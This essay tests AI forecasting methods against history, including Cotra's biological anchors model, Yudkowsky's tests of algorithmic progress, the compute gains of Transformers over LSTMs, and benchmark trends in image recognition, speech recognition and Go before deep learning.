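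An intern at Open Philanthropy tested the comparison with bees more directly. The task was few-shot image classification, which means sorting pictures into categories after seeing only one or a few examples of each. It seemed a fair choice because a transformative AI plausibly needs to learn new things quickly, and because both biologists and computer scientists had studied the task.

The data on bees came from an experiment in 2004. Bees flew into a maze past a sample picture, such as a landscape or a star-shaped flower, and then chose among four pictures on a far wall. A tube at the correct picture led to sugar water. During training, which lasted about three days and some 80 visits per bee, the correct picture was always identical to the sample. The researchers then changed the test so that the correct picture was a different picture from the same category as the sample. The bees still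 chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The intern compared this with an image classifier from 2019 and found that the classifier could match the bees with about a thousand times less computation. The bees had learned from fewer examples and had generalised from matching pictures to matching categories without being trained to. If a transformative AI also needed a thousand times less computation to run than Cotra assumed, her median would move from 2050 to 2035. The effect is so large because a factor of 1,000 in F becomes 1,000^1.8 in training computation, or 5.4 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to about 13 years at the rates above. The intern recommended moving the median only to 2045 because the comparison was so uncertain.

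That caution is justified. Rohin Shah, who had summarised Cotra's draft for the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that the classifier only classified pictures, while a bee also uses its eyes to judge distance and detect movement. A bee may also know the right answer but fly somewhere else. He guessed that a fair comparison would reduce the factor of 1,000 to about 20, which also gives a date around 2045. The pictures were so far from the bees that each probably looked like a blurred square of 20 by 20 pixels. Bees may also have innate knowledge of flowers that the classifier had to learn from scratch.

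The comparison is also weak as a hindcast because nobody could have run it in 2010. It uses a classifier from 2019, so it tests whether Cotra's ratio between brains and machines was about right in 2020.

Human vision is a harder test. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, has claimed that progress in machine perception would have surprised anyone using the framework, and the formula gives him some support. If seeing takes a tenth of the brain, so that F is 10¹⁵, and the horizon is again one second, training requires 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or ten times that with 2010 algorithms. With 2010 prices and $10 million, human-level vision becomes affordable in 2027. By 2015, neural networks already made about as few mistakes as a trained person on ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photograph. They used far less computation than GPT-3, which used less than a hundred-thousandth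 of the amount predicted with 2010 algorithms.

Naming objects is only a small part of seeing, as a defender of the framework could reply, but nobody knows how small. If it takes a ten-thousandth of the brain instead of a tenth, the same calculation gives 2012. A modeller who knows when the ImageNet breakthrough came can choose a fraction that gives the right date, so this test would be convincing only if someone had fixed the fraction beforehand.

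### If the model gives only a bound

An early arrival matters less if Cotra's dates are upper limits. Karnofsky defends the model on these grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he also agrees with critics about most of its specific weaknesses.

He argues that the model describes one expensive way to build transformative AI, and that by the time developers can afford it, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one. The median is therefore a soft upper bound, meaning a date by which transformative AI is more likely than not to have arrived. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra making the same argument without fully adopting its conclusion. Other considerations pushed her estimates later, so she preferred to read the median as a rough central estimate. She expected the model to overstate the probability for dates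 as early as 2025 and understate it for dates like 2075. At the early dates, a lack of training data or testing could hold developers back even if they could afford the computation.

Yudkowsky answers that a bound holds only if the expensive method works. He suspected that if developers scaled up GPT-3's design to the size of a brain, it would stop improving at about the level people then expected of GPT-4. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply compared relying on GPT-3's design to forecasting AI by scaling up the neural networks of 2005. Another thought suitable training data might run out before money did. In this commenter's view, language modeling was a lucky case because people had already written so much text, and nobody knew what data would teach a program to do everything else. Someone else replied that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend $1 billion on having 2,000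 professionals prepare data for five years.

If the model's estimate is read as an upper bound, a hindcast can count against it only when developers have long been able to afford the computation, have seriously tried, and still cannot build the system. An early arrival is consistent with the bound, no matter how early it is. Human-level image recognition in 2015 counts against 2027 as a central estimate, but it is what one would expect if 2027 was an upper bound.

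By that standard, the 2010 run that left out the cost of training has failed as a bound. Allowing a few years for slower price falls and larger budgets, the hardware it required was available by around 2020 even on the highest of the three estimates, but human-level AI had not been developed. The full model's main date is still in the future, so no hindcast can refute it yet.

Smaller milestones could test the bound. The calculation that makes bee-level vision feasible in 2010 also applies to the bee's other abilities, because F included the whole brain. If engineers had plenty of computation and still could not train a robot to navigate, forage and learn as a bee does, that would count against the bound, unless hardware such as the batteries or wings caused the failure.

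Because the bound is soft, one milestone arriving after its median date would be only weak evidence against it. If the bound is valid, each milestone has at least an even chance of arriving before its median date, so the chance that five independent milestones all arrive late is at most 1 in 32. A modeller would have to list the milestones in advance, including those that AI has not reached.

A bound can also prove correct only because it is too loose to be useful. For example, a 2010 prediction that AI would recognise photographs by 2100 would have been right. One of the commenters made this complaint about the evolution anchor, saying its requirement is too large to matter for timelines. Karnofsky replied that even this anchor gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century, which is far sooner than most people assumed when he wrote.

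## Whether old algorithms with more compute match newer systems

The 2010 run of the biological anchors model multiplied the 2020 compute requirement by 32 to undo ten years of algorithmic progress. Taken literally, this means that with 32 times as much compute, researchers in 2010 could have built anything that researchers built in 2020. People can check this claim because it is about the past.

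### Yudkowsky's two tests

Yudkowsky drew out this implication in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. If the compute needed for a task halves at a steady rate, older methods need more compute by a factor of

2^(years of missing progress / years per halving)

Cotra assumed that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky's first test concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all major language models have used since. Someone restricted to methods from before the Transformer misses about two years of progress, so under Cotra's assumption they should be able to match GPT-2 with between 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.6 and 2^(2/2) = 2 times its compute.

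In the second test, methods from 2006 should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, or three to four halvings. Ten years of progress gives a factor of 10 if a halving takes three years, 16 if it takes two and a half, and 32 if it takes two, so Yudkowsky's range is slightly low. He also estimates the total gain between 2006 and 2021 at about 50-fold, or a halving every 2.7 years.

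| Time per halving | GPT-2 test (2 years) | Go test (10 years) | 2006 methods in 2021 (15 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.6 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 years | 2 | 32 | 180 |
| 16 months | 2.8 | 180 | 2,400 |
| 8 months | 8 | 33,000 | 6 million |

Yudkowsky plainly thinks the old methods would fail. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were only starting to publish a method for preparing networks with several layers so that training didn't stall, and the method did not work for a dozen layers. A programmer with fifty times the hardware would have had no good way to use the extra computing power.

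Cotra replied in a comment that her definition is looser than this. Her requirement for a given year is defined for a team about the size of AlphaGo's, with two to five years to work and enough money to buy whatever computation its best plan needs, so it allows for what the team could invent in that time. She thought such a team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, but she wasn't sure of the ratios. The looser definition makes the model more plausible but much harder to test, since nobody can find out what a team in 2006 would have invented. Another commenter suggested that the halving time is an average and that some tasks progress much faster. If so, a forecaster also needs to know which rate applies to transformative AI.

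### New methods on old tasks

The 44-fold gain in image recognition, from which Cotra derived her slower rate, comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but dropped the question because the answer couldn't be observed. Instead, they took network designs published since AlexNet, trained most of them from scratch on the ImageNet photographs, and noted the point in training at which each one matched AlexNet, defined as having the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time.

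To match AlexNet's accuracy, GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. A 2018 version of ShuffleNet needed 25 times less, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the data and used half as much compute per pass. These figures are accurate to within perhaps a factor of two. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those 62 would lower EfficientNet's gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule that controls how quickly a network learns often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

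Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months, and the compute needed to match the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, halved every 17 months. The similar rates favour the model, because compute-anchored models need a multiplier that does not depend on the level of performance. But both rates were faster than Cotra's, and the rate in language was faster still. A 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, while Cotra's halving times imply a factor of 2 to 2.8. This comparison is close to Yudkowsky's first test and supports him.

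All of these measurements start from an old result and estimate how little compute new methods need to reach it. Yudkowsky's tests concern how much compute old methods would need to reach a new result, which can give an enormously different answer. For example, the last 28 passes of AlexNet's training used almost a third of its compute and raised its accuracy from 78.8% to 79.1%. A larger AlexNet trained on more photographs would have done better, but the study does not measure by how much.

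Hernandez and Brown suspect that most algorithmic progress on a task happens before any system can do it at all. They guess that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for learning video games, until it played Go like AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute. Cotra's rates would give a factor of two or three for those years. But Cotra treated the chance that a breakthrough makes a practically impossible task feasible separately from steady progress, so her steady multiplier may not apply to Go in 2006. A hindcast that uses the multiplier anyway, as the 2010 run did, leaves out those breakthroughs.

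### What the Transformer was worth

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, relied on statistics instead of retraining. They gathered over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sources of text, Wikipedia articles and a collection called Penn Treebank. Each evaluation gives a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. They fitted an equation of this form:

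loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

A model's effective parameters are its actual parameters multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its publication date, and its effective data is defined the same way. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates together determine how fast the compute requirement falls. The requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

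They separately estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The whole interval is above the factor of 2 in Yudkowsky's first test, so this is evidence against Cotra's rate. It isn't evidence against the idea of a multiplier, because the equation assumes one. Versions in which the exponents changed over time fitted the data nearly as well.

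The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency when extended from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues advise caution because their data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold, and some innovations may help only large models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists two other estimates that imply halving times of six and seven and a half months. This agreement is less reassuring because algorithms and compute improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

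In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. Their baseline was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, keeps a running memory, and was the leading type of language network before the Transformer. They took a small Transformer, swapped its modern components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTM to Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

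Published estimates for three changes that the experiments did not cover are a factor of about 2 for splitting a network into specialised parts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into units. Multiplying these by the gains from the tested changes gives a total of about 76, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, each at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Reverting four refinements made since 2017 barely changed how the Transformer improved with scale, so its growing advantage seems to come from its basic design.

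The total gain since the LSTM, extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, is about 3,360-fold. The switch to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of 2.6.

### Why such a gain has no yearly rate

Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves that show how this works. In these curves, C is training compute in FLOP, and excess loss is the loss above the lowest value any model could reach on the text.

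LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067
Early-style Transformer: excess loss = 74.9 × C^−0.089

To find how much compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C, set the two losses equal:

LSTM compute / Transformer compute = 0.000077 × C^0.328

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Times more compute for an LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.4 |
| 10¹⁵ | 6.5 |
| 10¹⁷ | 29 |
| 10¹⁹ | 130 |
| 10²¹ | 600 |

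Suppose a company switches from LSTMs to Transformers and never improves its methods again, while its training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Its algorithms would appear to become 4.1^0.328 = 1.6 times more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs. If compute grew tenfold a year, the apparent gain would be 2.1-fold, and if compute stayed constant, there would be no apparent gain. The choice of baseline matters just as much. For one series of growing Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues find efficiency gains of 63% a year measured against LSTMs and none measured against ordinary Transformers.

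A forecaster in 2010 could hardly have predicted that the Transformer's advantage would grow with compute. The record training runs of that time used about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, where the formula gives a factor of about 4, and most systems used far less. A difference of that size is easy to mistake for the effect of careful tuning, such as the gain Hernandez and Brown's networks got from a smoother learning schedule. By 2016, experiments at 10¹⁷ FLOP were affordable, and the factor there is 29, so someone with a Transformer would have noticed its advantage. They could still have missed that the advantage grows unless they trained both designs at several sizes.

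This is a problem both for the structure of compute-anchored models, which treat algorithmic progress as a separate trend, and for the rate of algorithmic progress they use as an input. If much of the measured progress comes from using the same invention at a larger scale, a slowdown in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too, and a rate measured on the small systems of 2010 would have been too low for the large systems of 2020.

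GPT-2's training took roughly 10²¹ FLOP. Extending these curves to GPT-2's performance suggests that an LSTM would need about 600 times as much compute to match it, whereas Yudkowsky derived a factor of 2 from Cotra's rate. This is the strongest evidence for his side, but it extrapolates about four orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller and the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stayed as measured, the factor would fall from 600 to about 150. The LSTMs may also have performed far below their potential, since few researchers have worked out how to scale them. Leaving out dropout, a standard precaution against memorising the training data, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

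Yudkowsky's first test also doesn't specify what text the old network may be trained on. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compare model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They write that, on a naive reading, their result implies that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) likewise suggests that better data and a handful of scale-dependent changes may explain much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. An LSTM trained on text from 2025 would gain much of that progress without any change to its algorithm, and would come closer to GPT-2 than one trained on text from 2016.

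### Old programs on new machines

Outside neural networks, a few people have run old algorithms on faster computers. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), who got old hardware and software for satisfiability problems running again. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. On this task, two decades of hardware progress made up for using algorithms two decades old, as a compute-anchored model would predict.

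In the comments below *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that uses no neural network. By his figures, someone using the newer algorithms could have won in 1995 with about 50 times less compute. This means the compute needed halved every 3.7 years, even slower than Cotra assumed. But Christiano also found that scaling up the old algorithms basically cannot produce modern performance. Yudkowsky cares about how much more compute old algorithms would need to match new ones, and in chess there may be no finite amount that is enough.

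Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm has a range of compute over which more computation helps, that returns fall steeply beyond it, and that new algorithms matter mainly because they extend the range. On this view, Yudkowsky's tests can fail and Cotra's forecast can still hold, as long as researchers keep finding new algorithms when the old ones reach their limits and the best available performance keeps rising smoothly with compute. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, asked why one smooth relationship should hold across very different algorithms. Nobody in the exchange had a good answer, and the 2010 hindcast depends on one because it uses the same rate before and after the arrival of deep learning.

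In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tested newer training methods on an old network. He rebuilt a network of about 1,000 neurons that LeCun and colleagues had trained on 7,291 tiny images in 1989 to read handwritten digits. He kept the network the same size but used a different loss function and a newer optimiser, shifted the images slightly to add variety, and applied dropout. Ho and colleagues note that these changes cut the error rate by 60%, from about 4% to 1.6%.

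Karpathy also trained the original recipe on about seven times as many images, which lowered its error only to about 3%. Modern methods therefore helped more than a sevenfold increase in data, which slightly favours Yudkowsky. But that increase is small compared with the roughly 100-million-fold growth in datasets and networks since 1989. Karpathy's laptop trained the old network about 3,000 times faster than LeCun's computer had, but further improvement required a larger network and more images, and therefore more computation than LeCun had available.

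### Running the tests

Nobody seems to have run either of Yudkowsky's tests as he stated them. If the factor of 600 is right, matching GPT-2 with an LSTM would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the training compute of GPT-3. A large developer could afford that, though LSTMs are awkward to spread over many chips because they process words in sequence. A partial test, using an LSTM to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, would take only about a five-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. The curves predict that the LSTM would need about 60 times as much compute as the Transformer, and a factor closer to 30 would suggest that the Transformer's advantage had stopped growing.

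The Go test needs a clearer definition because Yudkowsky does not say whether he means the computation used to train AlphaGo's networks or the computation used to search for moves during each game. Go programs in 2006 had no comparable training phase, so extra hardware would mostly have let them search longer. The simplest version of the test would have a strong 2006 program play professionals using 16 times the hardware that AlphaGo used in its matches.

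## Image, speech and Go benchmarks before deep learning

A forecaster can extrapolate benchmark scores without estimating how much compute an old algorithm would need. Researchers in image recognition, speech recognition and Go all kept such scores before deep learning displaced the leading methods, so we can extend the trend from just before each breakthrough and see how far off the forecast would have been.

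### Two years of ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs trained on about 1.2 million photographs and then named the objects in new ones, choosing from 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

The winning error rate in the ImageNet challenge was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that both winners trained a fairly simple classifier on hand-designed image features. In 2012, AlexNet learned its own features from the raw colour values and had an error rate of 16.4%. The other leading teams that year still used the older approach and had error rates near 27%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's.

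AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* asks whether this was a break in the trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the procedure, which measures a jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = progress since the last result / past progress per year − years since the last result

For AlexNet this is (25.8 − 16.4) / (28.2 − 25.8) − 1, or about 3 years. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It also measured AlexNet using the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The jump was 4 years on the logarithmic scale and 6 on the reciprocal scale, so it was below the ten-year threshold on all three scales.

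The table adds what the first two contests would have implied for other outcomes.

| Scale | Forecast for 2012 | AlexNet's jump | Error rate needed for a ten-year jump | Year the trend reaches 5.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 23.4% | 3 years | None low enough | 2020 |
| Logarithm | 23.6% | 4 years | 9.7% | 2029 |
| Reciprocal | 23.8% | 6 years | 13.3% | 2059 |

AI Impacts' finding is weak evidence that AlexNet was on trend. On the plain error scale, the test could not have found a ten-year jump, because even a program that made no mistakes would have gained only 9.75 years. Results on the other scales depend heavily on a single contest. If the 2011 winner had had an error rate of 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the same result from AlexNet would have been a jump of 10.5 years on the logarithmic scale. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier results, and ImageNet had exactly two. It calls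 the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

The last column of the table is more worrying for a forecaster. The three scales give almost identical results for 2012, but their dates for when programs would reach an error rate of 5.1%, which the better of two trained people achieved on 1,500 of the test photographs, differ by up to 39 years. All three dates are too late, since *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning error rates of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the contest.

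Including AlexNet's 2012 result would have made the forecast much more accurate. A logarithmic line from 2010 to 2012 reaches 5.1% in 2016, only a year late. But a cautious forecaster might not have drawn that line. AI Impacts' own rule is to wait for a second fast result before treating a faster rate as the new trend.

### Had PASCAL VOC flattened?

PASCAL VOC, a European contest, ran for longer, from 2005 to 2012, but most of the extra years are unusable to a forecaster. The first contest had only four kinds of object, and *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Homepage* describes its images as less challenging than later ones. The organisers then replaced the data every year until 2008. From 2009 they kept the old images and added new ones, so in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* Everingham, Eslami and colleagues could score all later entries on the 2009 test.

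Contest results don't support the claim in Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* that accuracy at object detection, which means finding where an object is in an image, began to rise in 2012 or 2013 "after years of nothing". The contest measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a program for finding objects without raising false alarms. *Low-Power Computer Vision* (2019) reports that this score rose from 0.28 to 0.41 for detection, and from 0.65 to 0.82 for the easier task of saying which objects an image contains, apparently between 2009 and 2012. Everingham and colleagues found that the best score on the easier task rose over those years for all twenty kinds of object, though not in every year. Detection scores rose less clearly, but they did rise for most kinds.

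Some of the gain probably came from extra training data, since the number of training images grew from 7,054 to 11,540. But the older methods could still be improved, since a program that Everingham and colleagues made by combining the 2012 entries beat the best single entry on 17 of the 20 kinds of object.

Deep learning still brought a modest jump in detection. *SLAM with Objects using a Nonparametric Pose Graph* (2017) compares the best older method, which scored 33.4% on the 2010 data, with R-CNN, one of the first detectors built on a deep network, which scored 53.7%. If contest scores had kept rising by 4.3 percentage points a year from 41% in 2012, they would have reached R-CNN's level in late 2015. R-CNN was out by 2014, a year or two ahead of that trend, though the test images were not quite the same.

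Using PASCAL VOC data would also have improved the ImageNet forecast. On PASCAL VOC, the easier task, the distance from a perfect score halved in about three years. Applying that pace to ImageNet's error rate from 2011 gives a forecast of 5.1% in 2018 instead of 2029, only three years late. This extrapolation is rough because PASCAL VOC scores are average precision rather than error rates, but a forecaster of progress in image recognition still had good reason to look at both benchmarks.

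### The speech recognition plateau

Researchers in speech recognition had the opposite problem. Their data series looked long enough, but it had stopped improving. The usual measure is the word error rate, roughly the share of words a program gets wrong, which the US standards institute NIST tested for many years. *Rest in Peas* (Robert Fortner, 2010) used NIST's results to argue that progress had stopped. By his figures, the error rate was 90% in 1993, just under 50% in 1995 and 20% in 2001, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found it unchanged in 2006. People got as few as 2% of words wrong.

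Fortner's numbers are rounded, and the plateau is based on two measurements five years apart. According to Fortner, NIST had stopped testing conversational speech, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had moved its money elsewhere once accuracy levelled off. Without those tests and its main funder, the field would look flat on a chart whether or not researchers could have improved accuracy.

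He also based his argument on how speech programs worked. They guessed which words were likely to follow one another, using methods that went back to the 1950s and 1960s. The text available for estimating those likelihoods had grown from about a million words in the 1980s to a trillion in 2006, and computers had become vastly faster, yet he wrote that adding data or computing power no longer made a difference. He concluded that the sound of speech does not carry enough information for a program to transcribe it without first understanding language.

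Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* called the essay "poorly informed" and said one might as well declare aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't fly people to the moon. This comparison defends the usefulness of existing products more than it disputes the plateau. A comment by Jeff Foley, reported on EconLog (2010), did dispute the plateau, arguing that speech recognition was still progressing.

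Error rates then fell quickly as developers adopted deep networks. Google reported that its error rate fell from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015. In August 2017 Microsoft reported 5.1% on recorded telephone conversations from a 2000 NIST test. Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, had given a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved by the end of 2017. He marked this forecast as wrong in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) because programs still struggled with noise, accents and several people talking at once.

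A forecaster in 2010 who expected the plateau to continue would have predicted a 20% error rate for 2017, about four times too high. One who dismissed the plateau and extended the 1995–2001 trend on a logarithmic scale would have predicted 1.7%, three times too low. The best simple forecast uses the average rate of improvement from 1995 to 2006, including the plateau. The error rate fell by a factor of 2.5 over those eleven years, and the same reduction over the next eleven gives 8% for 2017. These comparisons treat different recordings as equally hard, so only the rough sizes matter.

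Fortner was probably right that the methods of the time had reached their limit, but he wrongly expected their replacement to need a prior understanding of language. The replacement was another statistical method trained on large amounts of data with a lot of computation, an approach he thought had stopped working.

### Go before AlphaGo

Go has the longest and messiest record of the three. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* charts games between people and leading programs back to 1989. The programs' hardware ranged from two-core laptops, still in use in November 2014, to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips that AlphaGo used in October 2015. The human players' ranks come from several rating systems that do not match. People also learn a program's weaknesses, and according to another page on the site, someone who plays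 the same program repeatedly can improve by nine handicap stones or more. A handicap stone is an extra move at the start of the game, worth about one amateur grade, or dan.

Until 2006 the best Go programs were about as strong as an average amateur. Programs then began using Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many random games from it. Pascutto, in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, says this was the first time a Go program's strength grew with its hardware. Zen reached 1 dan on the KGS Go server around the middle of 2009 and 5 dan in June 2011 (*Computers reach 5d on KGS*, 2011), then 6 dan by March 2012 (*Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 2012). Its progress then slowed. In January 2016 a new version with neural networks briefly reached the 7 dan range.

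A second server, CGOS, rated programs by having them play each other. Yamashita (2020), in *CGOS max rating graph*, describes slow progress from 2006 to 2012 and a big jump in 2016. The server was down from 2012 to 2015, so its chart has no data for the years a forecaster would most have wanted to see.

On computer-go.info's scale, a top professional is equivalent to 9 dan. Zen gained five grades in under three years, so a forecaster extending that trend in March 2012 would have expected it to reach 9 dan around the end of 2013. By the end of 2015, Zen's total gain was still five grades, now over six and a half years, and the same calculation gave about 2019 or 2020. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, so the first forecast was about two years early and the second about four years late. Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, had extended the trend in 2011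 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year early.

AI Impacts' formula gives the odd result that AlphaGo was more than two years behind schedule. Going from 6 dan in 2012 to 9 dan in 2016 amounts to less than two years of progress at Zen's earlier rate, but it took four years. By design, the formula does not count progress that arrives late and all at once.

Few experts made their forecasts by extrapolating trends. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in May 2014 that a machine would win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", and added that he didn't like making predictions. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, said in early 2015 that it would take at most five years. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had suggested about ten years in 2007. Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat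 a Human Champion in the Game of Go* quotes him as saying that the best programs at that time still couldn't beat good human players. Hsu's forecast was the closest of the three, as AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017.

### Was AlphaGo on trend for its hardware?

Some commentators said AlphaGo had arrived a decade ahead of trend. Brundage replied at the time that this compared a program on a huge cluster with programs on small ones. DeepMind's own tests showed that hardware alone could raise AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while most rivals had one or two. *Performance trends in AI* (2017) likewise notes that AlphaGo used much more hardware and data than its predecessors. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a passage in which AI Impacts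 listed, as a research project, the question of whether Go ratings jumped after adjustment for hardware.

Estimates from the time allow a rough adjustment. Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every one lost. In *Go has fallen to computer domination?*, a forum thread about the AlphaGo paper, one contributor estimated that ten times more hardware was worth about 200 points, with strongly diminishing returns. Blass also quotes another contributor there, who put AlphaGo on a single machine about 1,000 points above Crazy Stone and Zen. Running it on a cluster seems to have added only another 250 to 300 points.

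At 200 points per factor of ten, a lead of 1,000 points would take 100,000 times more hardware. Monte Carlo programs may have gained more from hardware than AlphaGo did. Hearn reports in *How long until a computer beats a pro* that the Monte Carlo program MoGo won 63% of its games against a version of itself with half the computation. That is about 92 points per doubling, or 300 per factor of ten. At that rate, the lead would still take nearly 2,000 times more hardware. A single machine in 2015 did not have that large a hardware advantage, so better algorithms must account for most of the gap.

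The hardware argument therefore explains why AlphaGo beat professionals in 2015 rather than a little later, but not why it was so far ahead of Crazy Stone. Brundage's other point is stronger. AlphaGo looks less sudden next to Facebook's program and the new Zen, which had already adopted neural networks, than next to the older programs in DeepMind's chart. Facebook's program had gained two or three grades within months.

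Hearn's post contains a real compute forecast, made after MoGo beat the professional Myungwan Kim in August 2008 with a nine-stone handicap. A 63% win rate is worth about half a stone, so one stone takes four times the computation, or about four years of hardware progress. Kim thought he would find the game hard at eight stones. Hence

8 stones × 4 years per stone = 32 years

and a supercomputer would match Kim in 2040. Hearn expected better algorithms to save perhaps a decade, and remarked that 32 years seemed surprisingly long compared with the ten that felt reasonable. The intuition was off by about two years and the calculation by 24.

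### Which axis to extend

A forecaster before 2012 had a sound reason to extrapolate the logarithm of the error rate, because a straight line in the error rate itself soon reaches zero, which is impossible. ImageNet's first two results lead to zero errors by late 2021, and the speech results from 1995 to 2006 lead there by 2013. Yet for ImageNet the plain error rate gave the closer forecast, 2020 for a level that programs reached in 2015, while the logarithm gave 2029. It did better only because a line that falls too fast partly offset a rate of improvement that was too slow, so recommending it now for its accuracy would be data snooping.

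Compute would have been hard to use as the axis in two of the three fields, although it looks more fundamental. Image recognition had no compute series to extend. In speech, according to Fortner, more computation had stopped helping, so a compute chart would have shown the same plateau. After 2006, Go had a measured relationship between compute and performance, which gave forecasters a good reason to choose compute, but extrapolating from it produced the worst of the Go forecasts.

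Hsu's forecast for chess was more successful. Pascutto recounts that in 1989 Hsu plotted the speed of chess computers against their strength, predicted what it would take to beat the world champion, and then built Deep Blue. Chess programs turned extra speed into deeper search throughout that period. In Go, the relationship between speed and strength changed with the algorithm. Faster processors hardly helped from about 2000 to 2006, then Monte Carlo search made them useful, and then neural networks made programs stronger at any given speed. Hearn had measured the slope correctly for one algorithm but had to assume that programmers would keep using it for 32 years. Better inputs would not have fixed this structural error, which is also why it would be worth testing 2006 Go methods on modern hardware.

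When benchmark scores are charted against dates, the trend reflects both new algorithms and growing computing budgets, but the chart doesn't show the budgets. Brundage extended such a chart by eye to predict that by the end of 2017, the best program's median score on a set of Atari video games would be 300% to 500% of a human tester's. The best program reached 434%, within his range. But Brundage notes that the best score achieved with about as much computation as earlier programs was only 223%. His forecast therefore depended on someone spending more on computation, which could not be predicted from the chart.

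For Go, plotting grades against dates was also the natural choice in 2011, since a handicap stone is meant to be worth the same at every level and the line has no obvious ceiling below the best humans. Extrapolating that line worked fairly well, even though it used no information about deep learning. For speech in 2010, the most defensible choice was to plot the logarithm of the error rate over the whole record, but the plateau at the end was hard to interpret. Go programs had barely improved for years before 2006, even on faster machines, and then one reached 1 dan by 2009. This gave a forecaster who knew both fields a recent example of a new algorithm ending a plateau, but no way to tell when the same would happen in speech.

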